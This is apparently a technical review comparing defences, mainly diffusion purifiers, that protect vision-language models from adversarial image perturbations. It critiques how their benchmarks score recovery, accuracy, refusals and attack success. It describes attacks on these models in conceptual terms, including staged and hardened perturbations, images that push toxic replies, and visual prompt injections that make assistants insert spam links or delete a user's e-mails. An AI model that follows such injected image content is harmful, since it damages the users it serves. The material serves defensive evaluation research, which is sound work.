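| FARE | 68.3 | 30.5 | 41% |

With DiffCAP, accuracy is 6.0 points below the original, with 4.2 points lost to the cleaning and 1.8 to the remaining effect of the attack. With DiffPure, the cleaning lowers accuracy by 7.2 points and the attack by 1.3. DiffPure therefore suppresses the attack at least as well as DiffCAP and ranks second only because it damages the images more. JPEG-DL damages them less than DiffPure does, lowering accuracy by 5.7 points, but the attack lowers it by another 23.0 points.

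FARE is a CLIP encoder that its developers retrained on attacked pictures, not a purifier. It replaces the ordinary encoder inside LLaVA, so for FARE, C and D measure accuracy with the new encoder. FARE's low score probably reflects a harder test as well as a weaker defence. An attacker who computes perturbations against the model attacks FARE directly, because the encoder is part of the model, but does not account for DiffCAP.

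Part of DiffCAP's lead over DiffPure may come from how Fu and colleagues set DiffPure up. They ran it at t = 0.075, a value its developers had recommended for attacks on classifiers. When LLaVA captioned photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, DiffCAP's CIDEr score was 11.2 points higher than DiffPure's at an attack budget of 2/255 and 11.9 points higher at 4/255. With DiffPure at t = 0.02, the lead shrank to 5.2 and 5.9 points, so about half of it came from DiffPure adding more noise than these small attacks required. The 2.5-point lead on VQAv2 might shrink in the same way. However, a low setting leaves DiffPure exposed to stronger attacks, and DiffCAP doesn't require anyone to guess the right setting in advance.

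The results with OpenFlamingo are similar. It scored 48.5% on the original VQAv2 pictures, 0.0% on the attacked ones and 45.3% after DiffCAP, which is a recovery share of 93%. (TextVQA, where small lettering matters, is a much harder test for both diffusion purifiers.)

In captioning, DiffCAP's recovery share can exceed 100%. LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO was 115.5 for the original pictures, 3.1 for the attacked ones and 116.9 after purification, a recovery share of 101%. The captions for the purified pictures differed somewhat from those for the originals and happened to match the human captions slightly better. A recovery share compares total scores, which can be the same even when the individual answers differ.

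### Defences that don't try to remove the perturbation

A purifier can do well in a test with saved attacks without producing a clean photograph. F3, which adds guided noise to change the model's attention, makes pictures look worse, yet it raised InstructBLIP's VQAv2 score on attacked pictures from 24.88 to 54.74. The score on the original pictures was 75.95, so the recovery share is 58%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 questions instead of 1,000, the purified score was 54.71 and the recovery share 59%, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky sample. F3 also lowered the score on unattacked pictures, from 75.95 to 63.26. Of the 21.2 points still missing after purification, 12.7 come from F3's own noise and 8.5 from the attack.

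The recovery share is fairly similar on most other models that Zhang and colleagues tried:

| Model | Attack | A | B | D | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 XL | Carlini–Wagner | 56.49 | 16.40 | 42.81 | 66% |
| BLIP-2 XXL | Carlini–Wagner | 57.96 | 13.33 | 43.95 | 69% |
| InstructBLIP XL | Carlini–Wagner | 73.11 | 19.12 | 53.69 | 64% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | Carlini–Wagner | 61.59 | 20.86 | 49.43 | 70% |
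| LLaVA-1.5 7B | AutoAttack, 16/255 | 76.19 | 17.19 | 54.92 | 64% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | AutoAttack, 16/255 | 77.37 | 17.54 | 55.55 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | AutoAttack, 16/255 | 80.47 | 22.66 | 47.58 | 43% |

Qwen2.5-VL, the newest model in the table, has the highest clean accuracy, the lowest recovery share and the third-lowest score after purification. The score after purification alone does not show how much more accurate this model was than the others before the attack.

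The ranking of purifiers can change with the pictures. On VQAv2, DiffPure beat F3 by about nine points. On questions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for ImageNet photographs, F3 reached 65.1% on attacked pictures and DiffPure 59.9%. DiffPure scored lower there because purification itself lowered its accuracy on unattacked photographs by 19 points, from 81.5% to 62.3%. It did remove nearly all of the attack's effect, since its accuracy on attacked pictures was only 2.4 points lower than on unattacked ones.

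*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, November 2026) is the newest of these defences and among the simplest. It began with an experiment. Chen, Ouyang and Wu suspected that perturbations depend on exactly where the encoder cuts a picture into patches, so they shifted attacked pictures sideways, with the pixels that left one edge re-entering at the other. In their example, a three-pixel shift restored the correct answer and a 14-pixel shift did not. A 14-pixel shift is one patch width in LLaVA-1.5, so it moves each patch to the next position with its contents intact, while a three-pixel shift mixes the contents of neighbouring patches. Measured by accuracy across the whole test, most shifts weakened the attack considerably, but the benefit dipped clearly at one and two patch widths. The dips also appeared with two recent models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B.

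SmoothShift combines such a movement with smoothing. For each picture, it randomly picks one of three filters that average similar neighbouring pixels, then a shift, a rotation or a change of scale. It needs no training, additional network or extra run of the vision-language model. The table gives its VQAv2 accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B | InternVL3.5-4B |
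|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures (A) | 76.4 | 80.4 | 75.8 |
| Attacked (B) | 30.3 | 14.6 | 34.1 |
| Original, SmoothShift (C) | 75.7 | 79.1 | 74.8 |
| Attacked, SmoothShift (D) | 69.8 | 73.6 | 71.7 |
| Attacked, F3 | 58.6 | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| Attacked, best other defence | 67.1 | 71.6 | 65.3 |
| Recovery share, SmoothShift | 86% | 90% | 90% |

These recovery shares are approximate because Chen and colleagues measured A and C on the full datasets but B and D on 500 randomly chosen pictures. If those 500 were slightly easier than average, part of the apparent recovery would be due to the sample. Scoring all four on the same 500 pictures would have avoided the problem.

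SmoothShift's most attractive result is probably that it lowers VQAv2 scores on unattacked pictures by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. It protects less well as the attacker's budget grows. With LLaVA, accuracy after SmoothShift fell from 61.3% at 16/255 to 46.8% at 32/255, where an older defence that compresses the picture's frequencies did equally well. Chen and colleagues compared SmoothShift with 13 other defences on LLaVA, but none was a diffusion purifier, so their results don't show whether SmoothShift is better than DiffCAP or DiffPure.

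Most of the benefit comes from the movement. With LLaVA at 4/255, movement alone gave 66.7% and smoothing alone gave 53.0%. Shifting a picture around its edges changes no pixel values, so the whole perturbation is still there but no longer lines up with the patches. In any test with a fixed attack, a high value of D therefore isn't evidence that a purifier has removed any of the perturbation.

Random noise seems to exploit the same fragility. Malik and colleagues found that an ordinary CLIP encoder's features for attacked pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to its features for the originals. Adding uniform noise to the attacked pictures raised the similarity to 0.71. The same noise changed the features of unattacked pictures much less. Whether the defence removed the perturbation or only disrupted it makes no difference to a user who receives one of the saved pictures, but it does matter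 if the attacker can prepare for the defence.

### How much depends on the attack

In two separate studies with attacks at 4/255, LLaVA-1.5 scored 68.5% on VQAv2 after DiffCAP and 69.8% after SmoothShift. The scores are similar, but DiffCAP gained 68.5 points and SmoothShift gained 39.4 because the attacks differed. The attack in the DiffCAP study, by Fu and colleagues, reduced the undefended model's score to 0%, while the attack in the SmoothShift study, by Chen and colleagues, reduced it to 30.3%.

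It is easy to run a weak attack on visual question answering (VQA) by accident. A question can have several accepted answers, so an attack that only lowers the probability of one may push the model to another. The attacker can repeat the attack with a different accepted answer each time and keep the version that lowers the model's score most.

Malik and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on LLaVA-1.5. The weaker one took 100 steps against a single reference answer. The stronger one began with several reference answers at lower precision to save time, then attacked the surviving pictures again at higher precision. They ran both on the ordinary encoder and on several encoders that other developers had trained on attacked pictures. The table shows VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255.

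| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | One reference answer | Several answers, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on attacked ImageNet pictures | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| FARE | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, trained on attacked image–text pairs | 45.3 | 37.6 |

The ViT-B/16 encoder appears to give no benefit under the weaker attack, but it is 13 points better than ordinary CLIP under the stronger one. With FARE, the stronger attack nearly halved accuracy but raised the lead over the undefended model from 9.4 to 19.1 points. Reporting only the points gained would therefore make FARE look better against the stronger attack, even though its accuracy was lower there.

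A weak attack can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Some prompt changes looked useful in an earlier study that used an attack with one reference answer. When Malik and colleagues tried them under the staged attack, the changes barely helped an ordinary LLaVA.

A larger perturbation budget doesn't make up for a poor attack. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 with one reference answer lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 28.4% to 26.3%. In Fu and colleagues' results, LLaVA scored 0.0% on VQAv2 at 4/255 in the main test, but 23.4% at 8/255 in a separate one. Any change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a well-optimised attack on the same questions can't do worse with the larger budget. The 23.4% therefore shows how much a simpler attack can miss. The AutoAttack results for F3 raise the same doubt, since LLaVA still scored 17.2 at 16/255.

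Using several reference answers doesn't seem to be enough either. Chen and colleagues ran up to five rounds per picture, each with a different reference answer, and kept the lowest score. Their undefended LLaVA still reached 30.3% at 4/255, slightly more than in the test with one reference answer. The second stage at higher precision may explain why the attack used by Fu and by Malik is so much stronger, though the studies also differ in other ways.

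Even a strong fixed attack has a further weakness. The tester normally selects perturbations by how badly they hurt the undefended model. If two perturbations both produce a wrong answer, the procedure does not favour the one that would be harder to remove.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, save several perturbations for each picture and score every defence on the one that works best against it. They also harden some of the perturbations by applying random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur to the picture while computing them, so that only changes that survive such treatment help the attacker. The attacker still doesn't know which purifier will follow, so the attack remains fixed.

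Hardening can change which defences look good. Lin and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B a page from a web shop and asked it to pick one of five products. They visibly perturbed the photograph of one wrong product, by up to 64/255. A diffusion purifier called DC-4 kept accuracy at 85.0%. The best of three simpler operations (JPEG compression, added noise and fewer colour levels) kept it at 40.0%, at settings that reduced accuracy on unattacked pages no more than DC-4 did. Such simple operations often do well against unhardened attacks, as SmoothShift's results show. SmoothShift wasn't part of this comparison, and choosing a product isn't the same as answering an open question, so SmoothShift might hold up better than JPEG did.

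An attack hardened against compression has to allow for the settings a defender might use. One of the attacks by Lin and colleagues allowed for JPEG quality settings between 60 and 95, but a defender might compress to quality 20. On photographs containing text, accuracy with such a defence was 70.6%. With the same defence, it fell to 58.5% once they added an attack that allowed for qualities from 10 to 95. About 12 points of the defence's apparent robustness therefore came from the earlier attacks not allowing for such low qualities.

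### Whether the same answers come back

Even with a strong attack, the four scores don't show which questions the model answers correctly. Here is an invented example with ten questions and two purifiers, X and Y:

| Questions | Original | Attacked | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3–4 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 5–6 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
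| 7–8 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 9–10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Number right | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The model answered eight questions correctly before the attack and two after it. Both purifiers raise that number to six, a recovery share of 67%. X restored four of the six answers the attack had spoiled, while Y restored only two and gained its other two on questions 9 and 10, which the model had got wrong before the attack. That might happen if Y blurred the picture and the model began to guess "yes" more often. X is the better choice for someone who wants the original answers back.

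The direct way to measure this is to follow each question through the test:

restored share = (questions right at first, wrong under attack, right after purification) / (questions right at first, wrong under attack)

For X this is 4/6, or 67%, and for Y it is 2/6, or 33%.

Published totals limit the restored share only loosely. In DiffCAP's test on VQAv2, if each answer is treated as simply right or wrong, the model got 74.5% of questions right before the attack, none under attack and 68.5% after purification. At most 25.5 of the 68.5 points can come from questions it originally got wrong, so at least 43.0 are restored answers. The restored share is therefore between 58% and 92%. For F3 on InstructBLIP, the same reasoning gives a range of 11% to 100%, assuming that every answer that was right under attack had also been right before.

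The true figures are unlikely to be near the lower ends of the ranges, because questions that a model gets wrong are usually hard, and purification rarely makes them easier. But even a few new right answers would noticeably lower the restored share. If they accounted for 5 of DiffCAP's 68.5 points, the share would be 85% instead of 92%.

Purifier studies do not seem to report this count. Lin and colleagues come closest. In one test they attacked only photographs for which the undefended model's answer had scored at least 0.5, and in their final web-shop tests they attacked only pages where it had picked the right product. This rules out gains like those Y made on questions 9 and 10, but it does not account for whether the attack worked. In their development test, one of the hardened attacks led the model to the wrong product on 37 of 60 pages. Pages that the attack did not spoil can still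 count towards a purifier's accuracy, so Lin and colleagues would also have to leave those out to get the restored share.

This would take very little extra work, because a tester already has all the answers and only needs to match them by question. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared answers in this way for another purpose. Its attack was meant to change a model's confidence without changing its answer, so an automatic check compared the model's answers to each question before and after the attack, character by character. They were identical for 11,959 of 12,000 items.

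For purifiers, requiring an exact match would be too strict. If the model said "sign" before the attack and "light" after purification, and both are in the answer key, the purifier has worked. It makes more sense to compare the answers' scores. VQA scores can be fractions, so this needs a cut-off, such as the 0.5 that Lin and colleagues used. A purifier that adds random noise may also restore an answer on one run and lose it on the next. Lin and colleagues purified each picture several times, up to 20 for some defences, and in many of their tests took the most common answer. A tester could do the same before deciding whether a question counts as restored, provided the deployed system would also take a vote. If the system would purify each picture only once, it is fairer to measure the share of questions restored in each run and report the average.

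## When a blocked attack does not mean a correct answer

A purifier blocks a targeted attack if the model produces anything other than the attacker's chosen output. That could be the right answer or a different wrong one. If the attacker's answer is wrong and the tester scores the same reply for both purposes, then

accuracy = 1 − (share of replies with the attacker's answer) − (share with some other wrong answer)

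Suppose 100 pictures show yellow shirts, and an attack makes the model call 90 of them blue. If a purifier eliminates all the "blue" replies, the attack success rate falls from 90% to 0%, but accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on what the model answers instead. Replacing every picture with a grey square could also reduce the attack success rate to 0%.

### CoDefend and its two tests

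Zhu and colleagues measured both outcomes for their defence, CoDefend, which has two parts. The first is the fine-tuned image editor, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It works on a compressed code of the picture, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end. In training, the network sees the code of the original picture with noise added and has to predict that noise, using the attacked picture as a guide:

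minimise ‖noise added − noise predicted from (noisy code of the original, attacked picture, instruction)‖²

The network thus learns to rebuild an original from its attacked version.

The second part adds a short text prefix to the user's question. To find useful prefixes, Zhu and colleagues searched for wordings that made BLIP and BLIP-2 more likely to give the true answer about a purified picture. They then fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2 7B, on the results to write prefixes for new questions. Neither part needs access to the internals of the model it protects.

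Zhu and colleagues tested CoDefend on BLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 with four attacks. Two of these, which they label BARD and TRANSFER, are targeted. The other two, VLATTACK and BSA, are untargeted, and the researchers used them only on BLIP. Each model captioned pictures and answered questions about them. For the captions, the researchers measured CLIP similarity and, under the targeted attacks, how often the attack succeeded. For the answers, they measured VQA accuracy.

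The same-attack test used a mix of all four attacks for training and held back 20% of the examples for testing. The cross-attack test used only BARD examples for training but all four attacks for testing. The cross-attack test is closer to real use, because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect.

### No successful attacks, and hardly any more correct answers

The table gives the cross-attack results for BLIP-2 in per cent.

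| | BARD, attack success | BARD, VQA accuracy | TRANSFER, attack success | TRANSFER, VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, no defence | 100 | 23.14 | 95.36 | 37.09 |
| DiffPure | 0 | 52.89 | 0 | 36.42 |
| CoDefend, purifier only | 0 | 64.46 | 0 | 39.07 |
| CoDefend, purifier and prefix | 0 | 65.29 | 0 | 41.06 |

All three defences cut the attack success rate to zero for both BARD and TRANSFER, but they raised VQA accuracy a great deal against BARD and hardly at all against TRANSFER. Under TRANSFER, BLIP-2 gave slightly fewer correct answers with DiffPure than with no defence (probably one fewer, as the percentages fit a test of about 150 questions). CoDefend's purifier raised accuracy by two points.

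CoDefend's purifier had trained on BARD and not on TRANSFER, which may account for part of the difference. In the same-attack test, where the training data included TRANSFER, the purifier raised BLIP-2's accuracy from 35.48% to 45.16%. But training can't be the main reason, because DiffPure trains on no attacks and shows the same pattern, gaining 30 points against BARD and losing a little against TRANSFER.

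Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when it controlled the caption, but they measured accuracy on separate questions, so a model could produce the attacker's caption and still answer questions correctly. MiniGPT-4 is the clearest example. With no defence, TRANSFER succeeded on 77.48% of captions, yet the model answered 66.89% of the questions correctly. These figures add up to 144.37%, so if each picture came with one question, at least 44% of the pictures produced both the attacker's caption and a correct answer. For BLIP-2, the same calculation gives at least 32%, which is most of its 37.09% correct answers.

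TRANSFER may have done little damage to BLIP-2's question answering, leaving little for a purifier to repair, or it may have done a lot of damage that the purifiers failed to undo. Asking the same questions about the original pictures would show which happened, but Zhu and colleagues tested unattacked pictures only on captioning. CoDefend's purifier recovered about two thirds of the loss if BLIP-2 would have scored 40% on the originals, but about 5% if it would have scored 80%.

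There is weak evidence for each possibility. MiniGPT-4, which uses BLIP-2's image encoder, answered 74.83% of the questions in its own TRANSFER test after CoDefend's purification. If both models were given the same pictures and questions, the purified pictures still contained most of the information needed to answer the questions, and BLIP-2 was worse at answering them. But adding the prefix in the same-attack test raised BLIP-2's score from 45.16% to 54.84%, so 40% is probably not the best it could do.

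On the same pictures, BLIP-2's caption score under TRANSFER rose from 64.94 with no defence to 78.41 with DiffPure and 84.09 with the full CoDefend. Zhu and colleagues cite this rise, together with the absence of any successful attacks, as evidence that their defence generalises to unseen attacks. That is fair for captions, but it may not hold for answers to questions, because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" needs only the main subject of the picture, while a question may be about a detail such as the dog's collar.

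(Their text also overstates the advantage in captions. It reports a lead over DiffPure of 3.6% to 6.8% in every same-attack test, but for MiniGPT-4 under BARD the table has 76.43 against 76.17.)

Summaries by others can easily leave out such differences. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, survey fifty papers and describe CoDefend as reporting substantial gains in robustness. Their five criteria are attack success, transfer between models, number of queries, fluency of the attack text and evasion of defences. Answer accuracy isn't among them, which makes sense for a survey mainly about attacks on language models. But someone choosing a purifier for VQA wouldn't learn from the survey that accuracy barely changed under one attack.

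### Defences that lower accuracy

With an untargeted attack there is no chosen output to count, so accuracy is the natural measure. It shows that some defences do more harm than the attack did. These are the VQA accuracies for BLIP in the cross-attack test:

| | VLATTACK | BSA | TRANSFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, no defence | 50.42 | 61.83 | 53.54 |
| DiffPure | 44.54 | 50.38 | 74.80 |
| CoDefend, purifier only | 58.82 | 64.12 | 88.98 |
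| CoDefend, purifier and prefix | 50.42 | 56.49 | 82.68 |

DiffPure lowered accuracy by 11 points on BSA and by 6 on VLATTACK, so BLIP would have given more correct answers if the attacked images had been left as they were. Zhu and colleagues ran DiffPure at its standard ImageNet settings, which add a fair amount of noise. If BSA had lowered BLIP's accuracy by only a few points, the damage from purification could easily exceed any accuracy that DiffPure restored.

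DiffPure isn't generally harmful to BLIP, since it produced a 21-point gain on TRANSFER. Against the same attack, it gave BLIP-2 no improvement. A purifier's effect on accuracy therefore depends on the combination of model and attack, and a test of one combination is a poor guide to another.

In the cross-attack test, the prefix also lowered BLIP's accuracy by 8 points on BSA, 6 on TRANSFER and 8 on VLATTACK, where it cancelled the purifier's entire gain. The prefix had raised BLIP's accuracy by 4 to 6 points on each of these attacks in the same-attack test, so the prefix generator had probably learned wordings that suit the attacks in its training data. With BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, the prefix helped slightly or made no difference in the cross-attack test.

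A tester who looked only at captions would have missed most of this. On BSA, adding the prefix changed the caption score from 77.56 to 77.47. On VLATTACK, the caption score rose from 76.58 to 77.26, while VQA accuracy fell by 8 points.

### Harmful output

In safety tests, an attack succeeds if the model produces text that its training should have prevented. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture with each of 1,200 prompts chosen because they tend to draw toxic replies. Automatic classifiers rated each reply on several kinds of toxicity, and the attack counted as successful if any rating was above 0.5.

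The DiffPure-VLM defence runs DiffPure with a small amount of noise in front of a model fine-tuned on safety examples and noisy pictures. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies from three fine-tuned models, with attacks at 32/255 and the lowest noise setting tested.

| | Unattacked | Attacked | Attacked, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 29.9 | 70.6 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.6 | 62.5 | 43.9 |
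| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 |

InternVL2 gave toxic replies to 29.9% of the prompts even with an unattacked picture, because the prompts themselves can elicit them. The attack raised this rate by 40.7 points, and DiffPure then lowered it by 37.2 points to 33.4%, so the final figure doesn't mean that a third of the attacks got through. A purifier succeeds completely in this test if it returns the model to its unattacked rate. Any further reduction has to come from the model's safety training.

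In MiniGPT-4 without the fine-tuning, attacks at 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 raised the share of toxic replies from 34.8% to 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2%. DiffPure brought all three down to about 45%, close to the 44.1% for unattacked pictures with random noise. It seems that DiffPure removed what made strong attacks worse than weak ones, but left a residue that affected the model much as random noise does. Wang and colleagues found that the residue also statistically resembles random noise, which is why they combined DiffPure with models they had already trained to tolerate such noise.

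A model can have a low toxicity rate without understanding the picture at all. The prompts don't ask about the picture, so a model that ignored it or replied with harmless gibberish would pass. Wang and colleagues measure helpfulness separately with MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about pictures, but they use only unattacked pictures and pictures with random noise, so the scores don't measure how well a model understands an attacked picture after purification.

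Toxicity rates can be misleading without helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues compared their own fine-tuning data with an older set called VLGuard. On unattacked pictures, InternVL2 gave toxic replies to 27.7% of the prompts after training on VLGuard and to 29.9% after training on their data, so VLGuard looks slightly better. But the model's helpfulness score on MM-Vet fell from 59.9 before fine-tuning to 42.9 with VLGuard, compared with 56.2 with their data.

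### Refusals

A model can also fail its user by refusing to answer. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such refusals to protect privacy. Its method, ImageProtector, slightly perturbs a photograph before its owner posts it online, so that a model refuses any question about it. Here the person running a purifier is trying to get round the protection, but stopping the refusals still does not mean the model's answers are correct. Shao and colleagues record both refusals and accuracy, which few other studies do.

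They asked LLaVA-1.5 about 100 pictures from VQAv2, three times each, and used GPT-4 to judge whether a reply was a refusal. For comparison they adapted two earlier attack methods to the same goal. These are the results when the person making the perturbation didn't know the question in advance:

| Perturbation | Refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92% |
| Adapted from a method for eliciting toxic text | 2% | 48% |
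| Adapted from a method for injecting instructions | 51% | 3% |
| ImageProtector | 88% | 3% |

The method adapted from toxic text was meant to make the model refuse, but it did so in only 2% of replies. It still cut accuracy nearly in half. About 50% of replies were neither refusals nor correct answers, compared with about 46% under the second method. Refusal rates alone would have made the first method look harmless and the second only half effective, even though the model could answer almost nothing correctly under the second.

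Shao and colleagues then tested DiffPure against ImageProtector. A single diffusion step reduced refusals from above 90% to below 20%, and two steps brought them close to zero. Accuracy fell from 92% to 82% with one step and to 78% with two. They conclude that DiffPure weakens the protection but also reduces accuracy.

However, they measured these accuracies on unprotected pictures that had passed through DiffPure. The figures show how much purification itself lowers accuracy, and presumably about the best accuracy possible on protected pictures. How often LLaVA answers correctly about a protected picture after purification is still unknown. It might be close to 82%, but the perturbation with 2% refusals and 48% accuracy shows that a model that rarely refuses can still be wrong about half the time. Shao and colleagues could have settled this by scoring the answers they had already collected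 to count the refusals.

### Combining two measures in one score

One response to these problems is to require a defence to do well on both measures. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, study attacks that make a model insert the attacker's text into its reply, such as an advertisement, a link or a command to other software. They argue that the correct response to such a picture is the genuine answer, not a refusal. They also point out that a defence can stop every attack by changing every answer, or keep all of the model's usefulness by changing none. They therefore rank defences by a harmonic mean:

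F = 2PU / (P + U)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of P, the percentage of attacks stopped, and U, the percentage of its original benchmark scores that the model keeps, averaged over thirteen benchmarks. It is high only if both P and U are high. With no defence, Qwen2-VL has P = 13.9 and U = 100, for a combined score of about 24. DiffPure stopped every attack on all four models in the study, but the models kept only 67.5% to 89.3% of their benchmark scores. With DiffPure, Qwen2-VL has P = 100 and U = 68.5, for a combined score of 81.3.

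Nguyen and colleagues' defence, also called AVERT, scores 98.7 on that model. It checks the model's first answer rather than purifying the picture. If the answer depends on unusual features in the model's internal representation of the picture, or would be about as likely in reply to an unrelated question, AVERT removes those features and has the model answer again.

The combined score is a clear improvement on attack success alone, but neither P, which comes from attacked pictures, nor U, which comes from unattacked ones, measures whether the answers about attacked pictures are right. U is a rough guide to this for DiffPure, which treats all pictures alike. AVERT's high U mostly reflects answers about unattacked pictures that it left unchanged. A version of AVERT that replied "I don't know" whenever its check raised an alarm would stop at least as many attacks. It would still get a high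 score, because the check raised an alarm for only 5.2% of answers about unattacked pictures in development, so its U would fall only slightly.

Nguyen and colleagues give examples where the model's answer with AVERT looks sensible. Asked about the weather in one picture, the model first gave the refusal the attacker wanted, but with AVERT it described a clear, sunny sky. In another example, the attack made the model send the user's question about a surfboard to an outside address. With AVERT, the model replied that the picture shows no surfboard. The attack success rate would be the same if that reply were wrong.

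### What counts as success

An attack success rate of 0% also depends on how the tester defines success, and Nguyen and colleagues use a different rule for each kind of attack. One kind succeeds only if the reply begins with the attacker's text. Another succeeds only if the reply contains at least 80% of the attacker's words in the right order, so a reply with 75% of them counts as a blocked attack. For commands to other software, the details of the command have to match exactly. These strict rules make sense if a nearly correct command does nothing, but they can count an attack as blocked even when the purified picture still distorts the reply.

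Definitions vary even more for agents that browse the web. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that some studies count a click on the attacker's content as a successful attack, while others require the agent to achieve the attacker's whole aim. It evaluates three levels of hijacking separately, which shows how far an attack gets before a defence stops it. Two defences with the same rate of completed attacks may differ a lot in how often the agent takes the first step towards the attacker's aim.

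Lin and colleagues define a successful attack in two ways in one study. On their web-shop pages, an attack succeeds if the agent picks the attacker's product. Each page has five products, so an agent that resists the attack can still pick one of three other wrong ones. On photographs containing text, an attack succeeds if it makes the answer less accurate, so blocking it means the answer is as good as before. They avoid the ambiguity by ranking purifiers on accuracy in both tasks.

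### Where attack success is the better measure

When the attacker's output would be harmful, preventing it can matter more than getting a correct answer. One attack in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues is designed to make an assistant issue a command such as deleting all of the user's e-mails. It succeeded in 61.0% to 88.3% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and never with DiffPure. A user whose assistant misreads a picture can look at it and ask again, but deleted e-mails may be gone for good, so a purifier that reduces the model's usefulness by a third could still be worth having.

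An attack can also succeed without lowering measured accuracy. Another attack in the same tests adds spam or a malicious link to an otherwise helpful answer. Without a defence, it succeeded in 87.3% to 98.6% of cases. A scoring program that checked only whether the reply contained the right answer would mark many of these replies correct.

The attack success rate is a narrow measure because it covers only the output that the tester looked for. Suppose an attack image is designed to make an assistant delete e-mails. If the purified image instead leads the assistant to misread an address and write to the wrong person, the rate is still 0%. For an assistant that can act on what it reads, a tester would do best to score every reply both for whether it contains the attacker's output and for whether it is correct, and to report how many replies fall into each of the four combinations. Refusals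 need a separate count, since a user who gets no answer at least knows that something went wrong.

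## What denoising costs on unattacked images and fine detail

A purifier normally runs on every picture, because the system can't tell which ones an attacker has changed. In ordinary use, nearly all pictures are unattacked photographs, receipts and screenshots. A purifier that stops every attack can therefore still make a model less accurate overall. The overall effect depends on purified clean accuracy (C) and on how common attacks are.

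### How common attacks must be

If an attacker has changed a share q of the pictures, the model's expected accuracy is

with the purifier: (1 − q)C + qD

without it: (1 − q)A + qB

Here, as before, A and B are accuracy on original and attacked pictures with no purifier, and D is purified attacked accuracy. The purifier raises overall accuracy once q exceeds

q* = (A − C) / [(A − C) + (D − B)]

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP with LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, using attacks at 4/255. DiffCAP lowered the score on unattacked images from 37.1% to 28.3% and raised it on attacked images from 0.0% to 28.9%. It therefore improves the overall score only if more than q* = 8.8 / (8.8 + 28.9), or 23%, of images are attacked. If 1% are attacked, LLaVA scores 36.7% without DiffCAP and 28.3% with it. On VQAv2, DiffCAP lowers the score on unattacked images by only 4.2 points and raises it on attacked images by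 68.5, so the break-even rate is 6%.

The formula counts all mistakes equally. If a wrong answer under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the gain counts tenfold and the break-even rate on TextVQA drops to 3%. The attack rate also isn't fixed, since an undefended model may attract attackers.

A developer could avoid most of the accuracy loss on unattacked pictures by purifying only pictures that a detector flags. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of unattacked pictures, and these were typical, DiffCAP would lower the TextVQA score by 0.4 points instead of 8.8. But every attacked picture that the detector missed would reach the model unpurified.

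### Reading text in pictures

In TextVQA, the answer usually has to be read from the picture. These are LLaVA-1.5's scores in per cent:

| | Unattacked | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | Break-even attack rate at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | |
| JPEG-DL | 34.6 | 27.2 | 21.1 | 11% |
| DiffPure | 20.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 42% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3 | 29.0 | 28.9 | 23% |

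DiffPure reduces LLaVA's accuracy on unattacked images by 44%. With both diffusion purifiers, attacked images score slightly higher than unattacked ones. This is probably chance, as DiffCAP's difference of 0.6 points amounts to three questions out of 500. After purification, the attack has practically no effect, and the whole loss of accuracy comes from the purification.

The choice of baseline therefore matters. DiffCAP's 28.9% accuracy on attacked images is 102% of its purified clean accuracy (28.3%) but only 78% of the original clean accuracy (37.1%). The first ratio shows that the attack no longer lowers accuracy after purification, while the second measures how much of the original accuracy the model has regained. DiffPure ranks above DiffCAP on the first ratio, at 106%, although it restores LLaVA to only 60% of its original accuracy.

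The usual definition of a purifier points to the original too. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) sets two requirements for a purifier P in front of a classifier c:

c(P(attacked)) = c(original) and c(P(original)) = c(original)

In both, the target is the output for the untouched picture.

Averages can hide how much denoising damages text in images. Fu and colleagues report that, in a separate test with settings for attacks at 8/255, DiffCAP lowered scores on unattacked images by an average of only 3.3. That average covers two models and four datasets, and it mixes caption scores with percentages of correct answers. LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy fell by 11.8 points, from 36.9% to 25.1%, while OpenFlamingo's caption score on COCO rose by 2.3.

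In the main test, DiffCAP raised LLaVA's caption score on unattacked COCO pictures from 115.5 to 120.4. When a larger LLaVA was asked whether an object was present, DiffCAP raised its score on a combined measure of missed and falsely reported objects by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Such rises suggest that denoising may not harm tasks that need only the main contents of a picture. Checking unattacked pictures only with captions, as CoDefend did, can therefore miss a large loss on tasks that need fine detail.

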